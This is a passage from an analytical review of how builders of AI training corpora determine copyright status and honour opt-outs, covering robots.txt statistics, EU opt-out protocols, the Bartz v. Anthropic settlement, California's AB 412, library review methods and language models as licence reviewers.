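The argument about government pages is reasonable as a ranking of risks, since a ministry's press releases are less likely to lead to lawsuits than a newspaper's archive. The argument has two gaps as a legal defence. First, the American rulings concerned companies that trained models, whereas MixtureVitae's builders intend to publish the text itself for anyone to download. Second, if fair use covers training on copyrighted books, as the judges held in those cases, it would also cover much of the ordinary web, and there would be little need to search for licences. Nguyen and colleagues do not promise that the dataset is legally safe, and they advise users to consult their own lawyers.

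The stricter builders want permission to redistribute text, which fair use would not give them. Kandpal and colleagues want to share their corpus so that other researchers can study it, and they note that an earlier EleutherAI dataset, the Pile, was removed after copyright complaints. An open licence lets anyone redistribute the text, wherever they are and whatever a court decides about training. Kandpal and colleagues also care about consent. Many websites began blocking AI crawlers in 2023, which suggests that their owners would refuse if asked. Van Oort and colleagues similarly assume that, in unclear cases, most people who publish material do not intend it for training.

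This reasoning leads them to different conclusions about machine-written text. Kandpal and colleagues exclude it because nobody has established whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce output that its user may license freely. MixtureVitae accepts it if the model that wrote it has a permissive licence. But a model's licence covers only the model, not the books and articles it was trained on, much as a collection's licence covers only the collection.

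Even when software identifies a licence correctly, it can be unclear how to comply with it. A dataset can give the credit that CC BY requires by listing each author, but tracing a model's answer back to the texts that influenced it is still a research problem. GPT-NL's team left out share-alike text, including Wikipedia, because a court might treat a trained model as an adaptation of its training data, in which case the model would have to carry the same licence.

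There is no agreed limit on how many licensing mistakes are acceptable. Biderman asks what a dataset builder should do after checking 1,000 papers and finding seven with the wrong licence, or seventy, and reports that each organisation currently decides with its own lawyers. At a rate of seven in 1,000, a collection of 6 million papers, about the number of scientific articles in one part of the Common Pile, would contain some 42,000 mislabelled ones. Because of sampling error, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 17,000 to 86,000. Even someone who read 3,000 randomly chosen pages and found no mistakes could conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than one page in 1,000 was wrong.

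## Can objecting owners and known protected works be filtered out?

Searching for licences leaves so little text that most builders of large corpora instead keep everything a crawler can reach, then remove pages whose owners have objected and pages that look like commercial publishing. This filter depends on good information about who has objected and which works are protected.

### Objecting through robots.txt

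Most website owners who object do so in robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on their site. The file lists the parts of the site that each crawler should avoid, and a well-behaved crawler reads it before fetching anything else. To keep out GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, an owner writes one line with the crawler's name and another that disallows the whole site. The convention dates from 1994, when owners mostly worried about overloaded servers, and it has no means of enforcement. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers put test files on their own servers and found that some categories of crawler obeyed them more often than others.

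Because robots.txt rules apply to crawlers by name, site owners have no standard way to refuse all AI training. An owner who wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to list every AI company's crawler and keep the list up to date. If the owner blocks GPTBot but forgets CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, the pages still end up in the archive that most open corpora start from. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, has proposed an extra line, Content-Signal, where owners can state separate preferences for search, live use in AI answers, and training.

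A bigger problem is that robots.txt applies to a site, while copyright applies to a work. Suppose a novelist publishes a short story in an online magazine that blocks AI crawlers, and a fan pastes the story into a forum that allows them. A filter that follows robots.txt removes the magazine's copy but keeps the forum's, and the novelist cannot edit the forum's file to change that. The result can also depend on the order of the steps. If the builder removes duplicates first and happens to keep the magazine's copy, the opt-out filter then deletes the story altogether. If the opt-out filter runs first, the forum's copy stays in the dataset.

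The same mismatch also causes false rejects. A blocked site may hold public-domain texts, such as court opinions or Victorian novels, and a filter that follows the file will drop them too.

The site's owner may not have chosen the rule either. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) distinguishes owners who write their own robots.txt file from those who copy one, switch on a setting or accept what their platform provides. It cites a 2024 analysis of Common Crawl data estimating that content management systems or search optimisation tools had generated at least 10 percent of these files. Cloudflare has announced that it will add its new line to the files it manages for customers. Many of those customers may welcome this, but the EU's exception stops applying only when the rightsholder has "expressly" reserved the work, and a developer could argue that a hosting company's default is not an express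 choice by the author.

### How many sites object?

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, was the first large measurement of these restrictions. It examined the sites behind three widely used training corpora and found that restrictions had multiplied within a year. In C4, a 2019 web collection, robots.txt files had fully closed off about 5 percent of all text and over 28 percent of text from the most important and best-maintained sources.

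Later counts use different samples, so they don't form a trend. Most of the figures below come from the review of earlier work in *Who sets the consent signal?*, and the figure for Common Crawl's crawler comes from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

| Sites | What they blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top news sites in ten countries, end of 2023 | OpenAI's crawlers | 48% |
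| 2,000 largest sources in three training corpora, 2024 | restrictive rules of any kind | 26.5% |
| Random sample of sources in the same corpora, 2024 | restrictive rules of any kind | 3.4% |
| Top million sites by Chrome browser data, 2025 | GPTBot, on the whole site | 10.6% |
| Websites examined in 2025 | Common Crawl's CCBot | 9.5% |
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file, 2026 | at least one AI crawler | 60.0% |
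| Misinformation sites, 2026 | at least one AI crawler | 9.1% |

Large sources were almost eight times as likely to have restrictions as randomly chosen ones (second and third rows), so the share of text behind a block is bigger than the share of sites. The last two rows imply that a builder who honours these files removes reputable news far more often than misinformation. The difference in popularity between the two groups does not fully explain the gap.

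Some of the blocking has little to do with AI. The study that found 9.5 percent of sites blocking CCBot also found 4.0 percent blocking Google's search crawler, and a site that blocks Google probably blocks every crawler. Other blocks are commercial. Some news publishers block every well-known AI crawler except the one run by a company that has bought a licence from them. A filter that follows these blocks would keep or exclude the same site depending on who is building the corpus.

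Websites also object in their terms of service, which often conflict with their robots.txt files. *Consent in Crisis* found that terms restricting crawling covered 45 percent of the text in C4, while robots.txt fully blocked about 5 percent. A filter that checked only robots.txt would therefore miss at least about 40 of those 45 percentage points.

Whether a sentence in a website's terms of service counts as a valid opt-out in Europe is unsettled. In the German case *Kneschke v. LAION*, a photographer relied on a photo agency's terms, which forbade automated downloading. The first court suggested in 2024 that ordinary language might be "machine-readable", since software can now understand it. The appeal court decided in December 2025 that the photographer had not shown that software could act on such a sentence in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. On that reasoning, the answer changes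 as software improves. Today's language models can read terms of service quite well, so a developer who trains in 2026 would find it harder to argue that its tools could not act on them.

### Europe's unfinished list

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs (European Commission, 2026). A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets out steps for meeting this duty, and the Commission accepts it as one way to comply. Under its copyright chapter, signatories promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, along with any later version that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, shows to be workable. They also promise to comply with other machine-readable protocols that a standards organisation has adopted, or that are technically sound, widely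 used and generally agreed in talks at EU level.

The Commission has been trying to produce that agreement for a year. It consulted from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. SCL, a British society for technology law, explained that the Commission planned to hold workshops next, then publish a list of accepted protocols and review it at least every two years. The first workshop, in June 2026, ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second.

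That account comes from *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on a technology trade association's blog, which complains that the Commission kept such associations out of the workshops. The post says that none of the seven candidate protocols is fit for purpose and singles out two. French publishers developed TDMRep, which lets a site declare its reservations in a dedicated file or in the page, and lets an e-book carry them inside its file. The other, from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), attaches the creator's statement to an individual photograph or document. The association objects that such metadata is easy to alter, that websites routinely strip it out, and that it cannot prove who owns the work.

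The industry has an interest in having fewer opt-outs to check, but it is right that metadata gets lost. A program that converts an e-book to plain training text discards the metadata unless someone has set it to read the metadata first, and copying and pasting a chapter always discards it. Still, of the available opt-out signals, only those attached to the work can follow a copy to another site. Robots.txt stays on the site that publishes it, which makes it robust but also means it misses the forum's copy of the novelist's story.

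Few owners use the alternatives so far. The 2024 analysis of Common Crawl data found a TDMRep file on only 45 web hosts. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news standards body IPTC, recommends thirteen techniques to publishers who want to opt out. A careful publisher might use several, so a developer who wants to respect opt-outs would have to check for all thirteen. The IETF is drafting a common vocabulary of preferences that owners could add to robots.txt. Slides hosted by W3C (2025), the main web standards body, for a meeting on TDMRep list the vocabulary's scope as a point of dispute.

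At the end of September 2026 the Commission opened another consultation, on copyright more broadly, with AI as one of four topics and a deadline of 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a position paper of 19 October, still lists the lack of an agreed opt-out standard as a problem and proposes an EU registry of opt-outs. For now, robots.txt is the only protocol that the code's signatories have promised by name to follow.

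The courts may not fill the gap soon. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar in *Like Company v. Google*, it can decide the case without ruling on the questions about training.

### Applying new objections to old crawls

Many corpora contain pages that crawlers saved years before site owners began blocking GPTBot. An owner who objects today keeps new crawlers out, but the old copies remain in Common Crawl's archive.

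The Swiss AI Initiative, a project of ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, filtered out text from objecting websites when it built Apertus, a family of open models released in September 2025. Its team applied the websites' January 2025 robots.txt files retroactively. If a site had blocked AI crawlers by then, the team also removed the pages that Common Crawl had saved from it in earlier years, when its robots.txt still allowed crawling.

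Applying owners' current opt-outs to older crawls probably matches what they want, since a newspaper that blocks AI crawlers in 2025 is unlikely to be happy about the use of its 2015 articles. It may also be legally safer. A developer who downloads an old crawl in 2025 makes a new copy, and an owner could argue that the opt-out in force on the day of the download is the one that counts.

The method makes errors because it applies a newer robots.txt file to older pages. A newspaper that closed in 2019 has no file to update, so its archive stays in. If somebody else has since bought the web address, the new owner's file determines whether the old owner's articles are kept. Sites that added a block in February 2025 were too late to be excluded. Because the filter works by site, it can also miss copies reposted on other sites, like any other filter based on robots.txt.

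### Blocking publishers and patterns

A builder can also try to recognise protected text without waiting for an objection. The Italian IT company Engineering Group did this for a model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, about a quarter of them Italian. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, describe the filter, which they added to public datasets that other teams had already cleaned. It looks for four kinds of evidence:

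- The page's address is on a list of newspapers, broadcasters, book publishers, academic journals and legal databases, such as bbc.co.uk, penguin.co.uk and nature.com.
- The text has the layout of a book or article, such as "Chapter 3", a preface, a table of contents or a run of page numbers.
- It contains a © or ™ sign, "All rights reserved", a licence statement or other legal boilerplate.
- It contains an ISBN, the number that identifies a book edition, or a DOI, the equivalent for scientific papers.

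The software combines several of these signals into a risk score for each record and removes records that score above a threshold. The amount removed depends almost entirely on that threshold. At least one signal appeared in 23.74 percent of records. The most common were news sites (7.88 percent), broadcasters (6.27 percent), ISBNs (5.85 percent) and copyright boilerplate (5.16 percent).

| Risk score | Share of records at or above it |
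|---|---|
| any signal at all | 23.74% |
| 0.3 | 18.8% |
| 0.4 | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.65% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 saves nearly 13 percent of all records from removal, or more than two thirds of those removed at 0.3. Ciarfaglia and colleagues call the higher setting more precise, but they report no human-checked sample, so it is unclear whether the extra records are mostly protected books or harmless pages. They leave the choice of threshold as a policy decision.

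The figures also fit poorly with Ciarfaglia and colleagues' statement that they remove any page from a site on their list of publishers. News sites alone account for 7.88 percent of records, but the 0.4 threshold excludes only 5.9 percent of the corpus. Unless the software deletes listed sites in a separate step not counted in the 5.9 percent, at least a quarter of the news records would remain at that threshold.

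The rules predictably reject some usable text because they detect publishing conventions rather than copyright status. Chapter headings appear in every Victorian novel and in most software manuals. Library catalogues and encyclopedia articles that cite their sources are full of ISBNs. DOIs mark both paywalled papers and open-access papers under CC BY, and nature.com hosts both. The third rule is the oddest because it treats licence statements as a warning sign. It counts a page that ends "This article is licensed under CC BY" as risky, although the Common Pile and MixtureVitae used that sentence as a reason to keep a page. The MIT licence is also permissive, yet it begins with a copyright notice.

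False accepts are much more common. A personal blog, a forum post or a recipe is normally in copyright, but it usually has no ISBN, chapter headings or copyright notice. Earlier cleaning had probably also deleted some notices before the filter looked for them, as may have happened with MixtureVitae.

This is better seen as a filter for works whose owners are likely to sue. Publishers and broadcasters have lawyers and a market to defend, which most bloggers lack. Such a filter can be a reasonable way to reduce legal risk, but it protects owners according to their resources. Engineering Group gives other owners an email address to write to if they think the company has used their work, and promises to leave the material out of future models.

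### From seven million files to a list of books

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* required a more exact method to establish which downloaded files entitled whom to a payment. Anthropic had downloaded about 5 million books from the pirate library LibGen and about 2 million from another, PiLiMi. This is the best-documented rights determination yet on material that a company gathered for AI training, although Anthropic states that neither collection was in the training corpus of any model it has released commercially.

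Judge Alsup wrote the criteria himself, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. A book qualified if it met all of these conditions:

1. It was in the versions of LibGen or PiLiMi that Anthropic downloaded.
2. It had an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's own product number.
3. Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
4. The registration came before Anthropic's download, or within three months of publication.

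Each condition has a practical purpose. Pirated files have untidy metadata, but an ISBN or ASIN links a file to commercial book data and, through that, to a registration record. Courts presume that the facts in a registration are valid if the owner registered within five years of publication. Timely registration also lets an owner claim statutory damages, which are set by law and need no proof of loss.

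The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives most of the counts.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Files downloaded | about 7 million |
| Works on the final list | 482,460 |
| Works for which the administrator sent a notice to a possible owner | 482,374 |
| Works for which at least one notice did not come back | 480,114 |
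| Works claimed by 16 April 2026 | 440,490 |
| Works whose owners opted out in time | 1,802 |

Only about 7 percent of the files correspond to a work on the list. The order doesn't give the number excluded for each reason, but the Authors Guild says the exclusions included duplicates, foreign editions, and many books whose owners had registered late or never. The 7 percent therefore doesn't estimate the share of files in copyright. Suppose two American novels came out in 2010, and one publisher registered its book within a month while the other waited until 2016. Copyright protects both for the same length of time, but only the first can be on the list.

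This is the main reason the list would make a poor exclusion filter for another company. It shows which owners could claim large fixed damages from Anthropic, and it depends on when Anthropic downloaded its copies. A book published in 2023 is missing because Anthropic took its copies in 2021 and 2022. If another developer had downloaded the same libraries in 2024, the same criteria would have produced a longer list.

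The court received 54 objections and comments on the settlement from individual authors, a group of Italian publishers and others. Many asked it to add books or drop the registration rule. *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?*, a post on Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, calls the ISBN requirement essentially unfair. The court overruled all the objections. It said that owners of missing books lose nothing, because the settlement ends only claims over works on the list. An owner left out by mistake gets no payment but can still sue.

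The list has an unusual advantage over the libraries' verdicts. When HathiTrust's reviewers wrongly opened a book, the owner bore the consequences. Here the court made the list define what the parties had settled, so mistakenly omitting a work does not change its owner's legal position. A filter cannot copy this certainty, which comes from the agreement, because a pretraining corpus has no agreed list outside which every claim stays open.

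By April owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works, and by mid-May they had claimed 447,576, according to Writer Beware. The British Library, by contrast, classed 31 percent of its sample as orphans. But the works that owners could claim were the easiest books to trace, since each had a registration and a commercial identifier, and owners could expect about $3,000 for answering. The administrator also had contact details from more than 170 publishers and several writers' organisations. Its expenses, including claims processing, were about $15 million, or $31 a work, more than four times the cost per volume of HathiTrust's first American review.

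Even with that effort, some owners learned of the case by chance. A co-author named Castells told the court that he never received a notice and heard about the case from his aunt, Esquivel, who had learned of it from a friend one day after the deadline. She lives in Mexico and could not understand the English notice. The court let both opt out late, but refused an American entertainment lawyer who had received several mailings and waited until June. The order's 99.5 percent figure counts notices that the post or the email system did not return, so it is an upper limit on the share of works whose owners the notices reached.

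### Could developers search a register?

A California bill, AB 412, would have legally required AI developers to match their training data against registered works. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it, and the National Association of Voice Actors, SAG-AFTRA and the Concept Art Association sponsored it. Early versions required developers to document the copyrighted works in their training data and who owned them, and to give any owner who asked a complete list within seven days. Later versions, which CalMatters' *AB 412* (2026) reproduces, covered only works registered, preregistered or indexed with the Copyright Office, plus sound recordings from before 1972.

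In a letter of 1 June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the duty impossible (EFF 2026). It argued that the Copyright Office offers no way to run mass automated searches, and that an owner may register a work the day after the developer has checked. Photographs, magazines and newspapers are often registered in groups, with little information about each item. A single website can also hold millions of posts and pictures, some registered and some not.

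The supporters answered at a Senate hearing a week later (transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, said that software for finding identical or very similar files dates back to 1993 and that storage companies sell it as a standard product. Bauer-Kahan recalled an earlier hearing at which a non-profit searched public AI datasets live for pictures of the legislators and got instant results. Tim Friedlander of the voice actors' association compared the task with aerospace, where companies track billions of parts.

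Zhao's claim is easiest to assess for text. Programs of this kind usually cut each document into overlapping runs of a few words and convert every run into a short code. If *A* and *B* are the sets of codes from two documents, their similarity is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of codes they share divided by the number of different codes in both together. Identical documents score 1. Saving a small sample of codes for each document makes it practical to compare billions of them.

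This measure finds whole copies but misses excerpts. If a web page has 1,000 runs and 700 of them come from a novel with 100,000 runs, the similarity is 700 / 100,300, or 0.7 percent, although 70 percent of the page is copied. To catch the page, the software has to measure what share of the page's codes occur in the novel, which requires a much fuller index of the novel. The bill would have required developers to recognise excerpts, and therefore to do this harder search.

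At the hearing, Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, questioned the accuracy of fingerprinting. A fingerprint has to identify one work and still tolerate changes to it, and Eisgrau argued that these aims conflict and make errors unavoidable. This objection is fair for photographs and short song lyrics but weaker for books, because two authors almost never write the same long passage independently. Eisgrau also said that it is often hard to determine who currently owns a work. A developer who must answer an owner's request needs to know this, but one who only wants to leave the work out does not.

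California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes a bill narrowed by the committee's amendments, which Bauer-Kahan accepted. The amendments addressed much of the opposition's case by dropping the duty to catalogue. Owners would send in their registration numbers, and the developer would have 30 days to check its datasets and reply. Each day of delay after that would be a separate violation, for which the owner could claim the greater of $1,000 or actual damages. Nobody would need to search the whole register, and late registration would no longer matter much, since an owner could ask again the next quarter.

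A registration number does not contain the work, and to search for a novel, a developer needs its text or its codes. Under the bill, owners did not have to provide a copy in a form suitable for training. Developers could ask for other necessary information, which might include the codes. For a photograph in a group registration, the number alone might give the developer very little information.

The bill passed the committee by six votes to two and then cleared the Judiciary Committee, but the California Senate Appropriations Committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026). The two-year session closed at the end of that month, so the bill would have to start again.

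EFF's objections are stronger against a filter than against the final bill, because a filter has to work before training, when no owner has yet asked, and would have to start from the register. Zhao's software can find copies of a work it is given, but it cannot provide the list of works or their texts.

When HathiTrust's reviewers found no renewal record for a book, they could take that as a sign that it was out of copyright. Works today are protected without registration, so a missing entry shows only that the owner did not register. The opt-out registry that Creative Commons proposes could make an empty search somewhat informative again, because a developer who found no entry could treat the work as available under the EU exception. That would be safe only if the law recognized no other way to object. Owners would probably argue that a compulsory registry is a formality, and that the Berne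 Convention forbids countries to make copyright depend on formalities.

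## Which library methods transfer to training data?

Several corpus builders already use libraries' decisions about the legal status of particular books. The methods behind those decisions are harder to transfer, because a HathiTrust reviewer had a title page, a catalogue record and about five minutes for each book, and someone filtering web pages usually has none of these.

### Reusing the verdicts

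Kandpal and colleagues searched HathiTrust's catalogue files for books published in the US before 1929. They found more than 130,000 that the Internet Archive had scanned for HathiTrust's member libraries, and downloaded the text from the Internet Archive. This part of the Common Pile relies only on publication date, so it leaves out the later books whose copyrights reviewers spent years showing were not renewed.

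The project accepts a statement about a text's legal status only from its author, from a government whose documents are free by law, or from an organisation with a very good record of tracing rights. Biderman names only two such organisations, HathiTrust and the Library of Congress, which supplied another 130,000 books.

Harvard's library relied on HathiTrust more fully. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a collection of 242 billion tokens from books that Google scanned at Harvard. HathiTrust keeps copies of the same scans under the same barcodes, so the team could look up each volume's current status automatically. Of 1,075,899 volumes, 983,510 were in the public domain, in the public domain in the US, or released by their owners under CC0. Another 16,902 were in copyright and 75,353 had an unknown status. HathiTrust returned no data for 71,402 volumes, so only about 4,000 of the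 unknowns can be books whose status it left undetermined.

A follow-up in August 2026 still depends on these codes. *Institutional Books* (2026) warns that the codes are occasionally wrong, that some volumes may be protected outside the US, and that users must make their own legal assessment. The second warning applies to books coded pdus, such as a novel published in London in 1925 by an author who died in 1960. HathiTrust can block that novel for readers in Berlin, but a downloaded dataset has no such barrier.

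The Dutch GPT-NL team got about 4 billion tokens of old text from the national library and several archives, including books, newspapers and writers' letters. All the archive works are at least 100 years old, according to van Oort and colleagues. HathiTrust has a stricter rule and opens a foreign book to everyone only after 125 years. A letter written by a Dutch poet in 1924 would pass the 100-year test, but if the poet died in 1975, the letter would probably be in copyright until the end of 2045. Such cases may be rare, because many of the works are several decades older than the limit and the archives may have checked death dates themselves.

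The corpora also differ in how easily someone can recheck a verdict. Harvard's barcodes let anyone repeat the lookup after HathiTrust corrects a mistake. The Common Pile aims to record the author, the licence and a link to the original for every document. GPT-NL publishes its documentation by collection. It takes 132 billion of its 207 billion English tokens from the public domain part of Common Corpus, a large collection by the company Pleias. Kandpal and colleagues note that Common Corpus does not keep full licence information for each document in all its sources. Anyone who doubts a particular text there may have to research its legal status from the beginning.

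Labels also tend to disappear as people reuse data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traces licences from datasets to models to applications. Permissive licences lasted through to the application 95.1 percent of the time, while every type of licence that imposes obligations did so less than 7 percent of the time. "Public domain in the US only" is also a restriction, and would probably be lost at least as often unless it is attached to each text.

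### The cost of reviewing every page

HathiTrust's first million reviews took more than 80,000 hours of staff time, or about 4.8 minutes each. C5, the collection of web pages with Creative Commons labels that supplied part of GPT-NL, has 147.7 million documents. At the same pace, reviewing them would take

147.7 million × 4.8 minutes ≈ 709 million minutes ≈ 11.8 million hours.

The review would take about 5,900 full-time reviewers one year. The libraries found that reviewers did best at six to ten hours a week, and on that schedule it would take nearly 30,000 of them. It would cost about $1 billion at $7 a volume, the cost of HathiTrust's first American review.

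The real figure would be lower, because C5 contains repeat visits to the same pages from seven crawls and a web page takes less time to review than a book. But even at 30 seconds a page, the review would take 1.2 million hours. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens with the same average document length would have about 100 times as many documents as C5.

Item-by-item review was practical for libraries because books are long. Harvard's volumes average nearly 250,000 tokens and C5's documents about 1,000, so a five-minute decision about a book covers roughly 250 times as much text as one about a C5 document.

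### Reviewing websites instead

A reviewer who approves a whole website settles the status of all its pages at once. The table compares the work, using figures from the Common Pile. Its check of the 1,000 sites with the most Creative Commons text left 537 sites with about 51 million pages. The table's times per site and its 30-second figure are guesses.

| What people review | Time for each | Total hours |
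|---|---|---|
| Every page in C5, at the libraries' pace | 4.8 minutes | 11.8 million |
| Every page in C5, at a glance | 30 seconds | 1.2 million |
| Every page on the 537 approved sites | 4.8 minutes | 4.1 million |
| The 1,000 sites | 2 hours | 2,000 |
| The 1,000 sites, plus 300 random pages on each | 7 hours | 7,000 |

HathiTrust's pilot with Spanish books saved work in a similar way by grouping the books by author, since one death date applies to all of an author's books. Grouping web pages by site may not work as well because a site can have thousands of authors.

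Approving a whole site assumes that the person who posted the licence had the right to license everything on it, that nobody has added other people's work, and that none of this changed during the years the crawls cover. The Common Pile's snapshots run from 2013 to 2024. If a company bought a lapsed web address in 2020 and published its own articles there under CC BY, the licence would cover only the company's pages, not the previous owner's.

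The legal status of Wikipedia's text depends heavily on its contributors' promises. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), which describes a corpus that excludes Wikipedia, points out that each page combines the work of several contributors. Wikipedia's terms let a contributor import text from elsewhere if the contributor guarantees that its licence is compatible. Volunteer editors remove a lot of copied text, so it is safer to assume that text is properly licensed on Wikipedia than on most sites that anyone can edit.

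The last row of the table is a way to test the assumption. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen pages from a site and finds nothing wrong, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the site's pages are mislabelled. At a minute a page, that adds five hours a site. The reviewer would catch song lyrics and quoted chapters, but could miss an unfamiliar article that a contributor had copied.

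Reviewing site by site also discards small sites that nobody has time to read. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) reported 259.7 million pages with Creative Commons marks from an earlier stage of the Common Pile. If the two counts are comparable, the approved sites held only about a fifth of those pages, and the rest were on sites that failed review or were never checked.

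Opt-outs can sometimes be reviewed in even larger units. *Who sets the consent signal?* covers 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and matches their robots.txt files against the templates of companies that host websites and online shops. Default settings chosen by these companies accounted for 15 to 78 percent of opt-outs, depending on the country. In the Czech Republic, a single shop platform's template produced 78 percent of them, and the platform seems to have added the opt-out line to its shops in one update in August or September 2026. A reviewer who understood that template could classify most Czech opt-outs in an afternoon. But the objection might be the platform's rather than the shop owners', a doubt that Cloudflare's managed files also raise.

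### What a web page lacks

Library reviewers could usually settle a book's status from evidence that publishers, cataloguers and the Copyright Office had already created for other purposes.

| Evidence for a book | What it helped to decide | On a web page | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title page | who wrote and published it | often a username, a company name or nothing | author fields in the page's code, the site's "about" page |
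| Publication date | whether copyright had expired | often missing, or only the date of the last change | the date when a crawler first saved the text |
| Catalogue record | country, edition, government authorship | none | the web address and the site's terms |
| Renewal register | whether the owner had extended the copyright | none, because copyright no longer depends on renewal | opt-out files, or a future registry |
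| Copies in other libraries | whether the scan was incomplete | copies on other sites | comparing the copies |

Text written for the web is too recent for its copyright to have expired, so when checking for expiry, the missing date matters mainly for old books that someone has posted online. A date would be more useful for detecting licence laundering. If an article appears on a CC BY blog in 2022 and a crawler saved the same article from a magazine's site in 2019, the blogger probably copied it.

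Crawl archives don't reliably show who published a text first. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a magazine that blocks its crawler may be absent while a copy of its text on another site is included. *Who sets the consent signal?* measured this gap with a random sample of Slovak web addresses. Among working sites, 2.94 percent of those on the list derived from Common Crawl had opted out of AI training, compared with 4.78 percent of those missing from it. A dataset builder who treats the earliest archived copy as the original would most often misidentify the work of owners who try hardest to keep crawlers out.

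Baack and colleagues recommend saving evidence of a page's legal status when the crawler collects it, including the address, the date, the licence, the hidden metadata and the method used to judge that status. This takes little effort, but many cleaning programs discard the information. They also point to the International Standard Content Code, an identifier that software calculates from a work's content. Unlike an ISBN, it does not need a publisher to assign it. Two people with the same text can calculate matching codes, but the code does not show who owns the text.

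### Language models as reviewers

Software may read the available evidence much faster than people can, though it cannot supply missing evidence. Reading copyright renewals is the task closest to the libraries' own work. EleutherAI wants to identify more American books whose copyright was never renewed, using registration and renewal records transcribed by the New York Public Library. Some of the renewal records are unstructured text, so the team had a language model extract the title, author, date and registration number.

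Baack and colleagues tested the model on records with known answers. It was right on 96.58 percent of titles, 97.20 percent of registration numbers, 90.25 percent of authors and 87.66 percent of dates. They say that errors in the author or date cannot cause a book to be wrongly cleared. That happens only when the model gets both the title and the registration number wrong, which leaves the book's renewal unmatched. They calculate a 0.09 percent chance of this, or about 380 of 424,059 books.

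That calculation assumes the two mistakes are independent, which they probably are not, because a smudged or badly transcribed record makes both fields hard to read. If the model got the title wrong every time it got the number wrong, the error rate would be 2.8 percent, or nearly 11,900 books. The true figure is somewhere between, but the two accuracy scores alone are not enough to calculate it. The test records also had tidy fields, so untidy records may be harder.

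Baack and colleagues also misstate the law, giving owners 20 years before renewal instead of 28. This is probably only a slip in the write-up, but a mistake like that in the software would affect every book. Adler and colleagues had advised having a legal expert check a project's assumptions before it starts.

Models are also fairly good at reading licences. Wang et al. (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, gave models the full text of a licence and asked whether it allows, forbids or requires each of 23 terms, such as commercial use or distribution. If a model contradicted itself, the software made it reread the text, up to three times. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 88 percent on 124 software licences and 89 percent on 16 licences written for AI models, compared with 76 and 81 percent for the best earlier tool. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of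 a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

Famous licences appear many times in the models' training text, so a model's answers about the MIT licence might come from training rather than from the text it is given. Wang et al. therefore changed one term in each licence and tested the models again. DeepSeek-V3's score fell by at most two points, which suggests that its answers were based on the text provided.

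A score of 88 percent per term is less impressive for deciding whether a licence is open, because that depends on several terms. A model that was right 88 percent of the time on each of three terms, with independent mistakes, would get all three right for only 68 percent of licences. A filter can avoid these errors for standard licences by matching their text exactly, and use a model only for custom ones.

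Terms of service are harder. Most of the evidence comes from privacy policies, which are similar documents that people have already labelled by hand. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), the best model's F1 score against human labels was 79.4 percent, higher than the agreement score of four of the nine human annotators, so the paper compares the model to one extra annotator. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), a model matched the human labels on 81.3 percent of passages where all three annotators had agreed, but on only 57.7 percent of the rest. A model reviewer would therefore be weakest on the cases that the libraries sent to experts.

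*Who sets the consent signal?* used a language model to check its rule-based classifier. The two agreed on 299 of 300 websites and on 40 of 49 opt-outs written in ordinary language. Both figures measure agreement between two programs, like the agreement between two HathiTrust reviewers. The model's labels were the only standard for judging whether the classifier was correct.

These tests mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Even with better models, double review does not work the way it did in the libraries, because the models' mistakes are not independent.

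The simplest case is two copies of one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers repeatedly asked small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. A model's answers to the same question varied independently around a wrong average, so combining more of them brought the estimate closer to that average. Using a different model helped less than one might expect, because two models' errors on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.65 even after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases.

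Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes.

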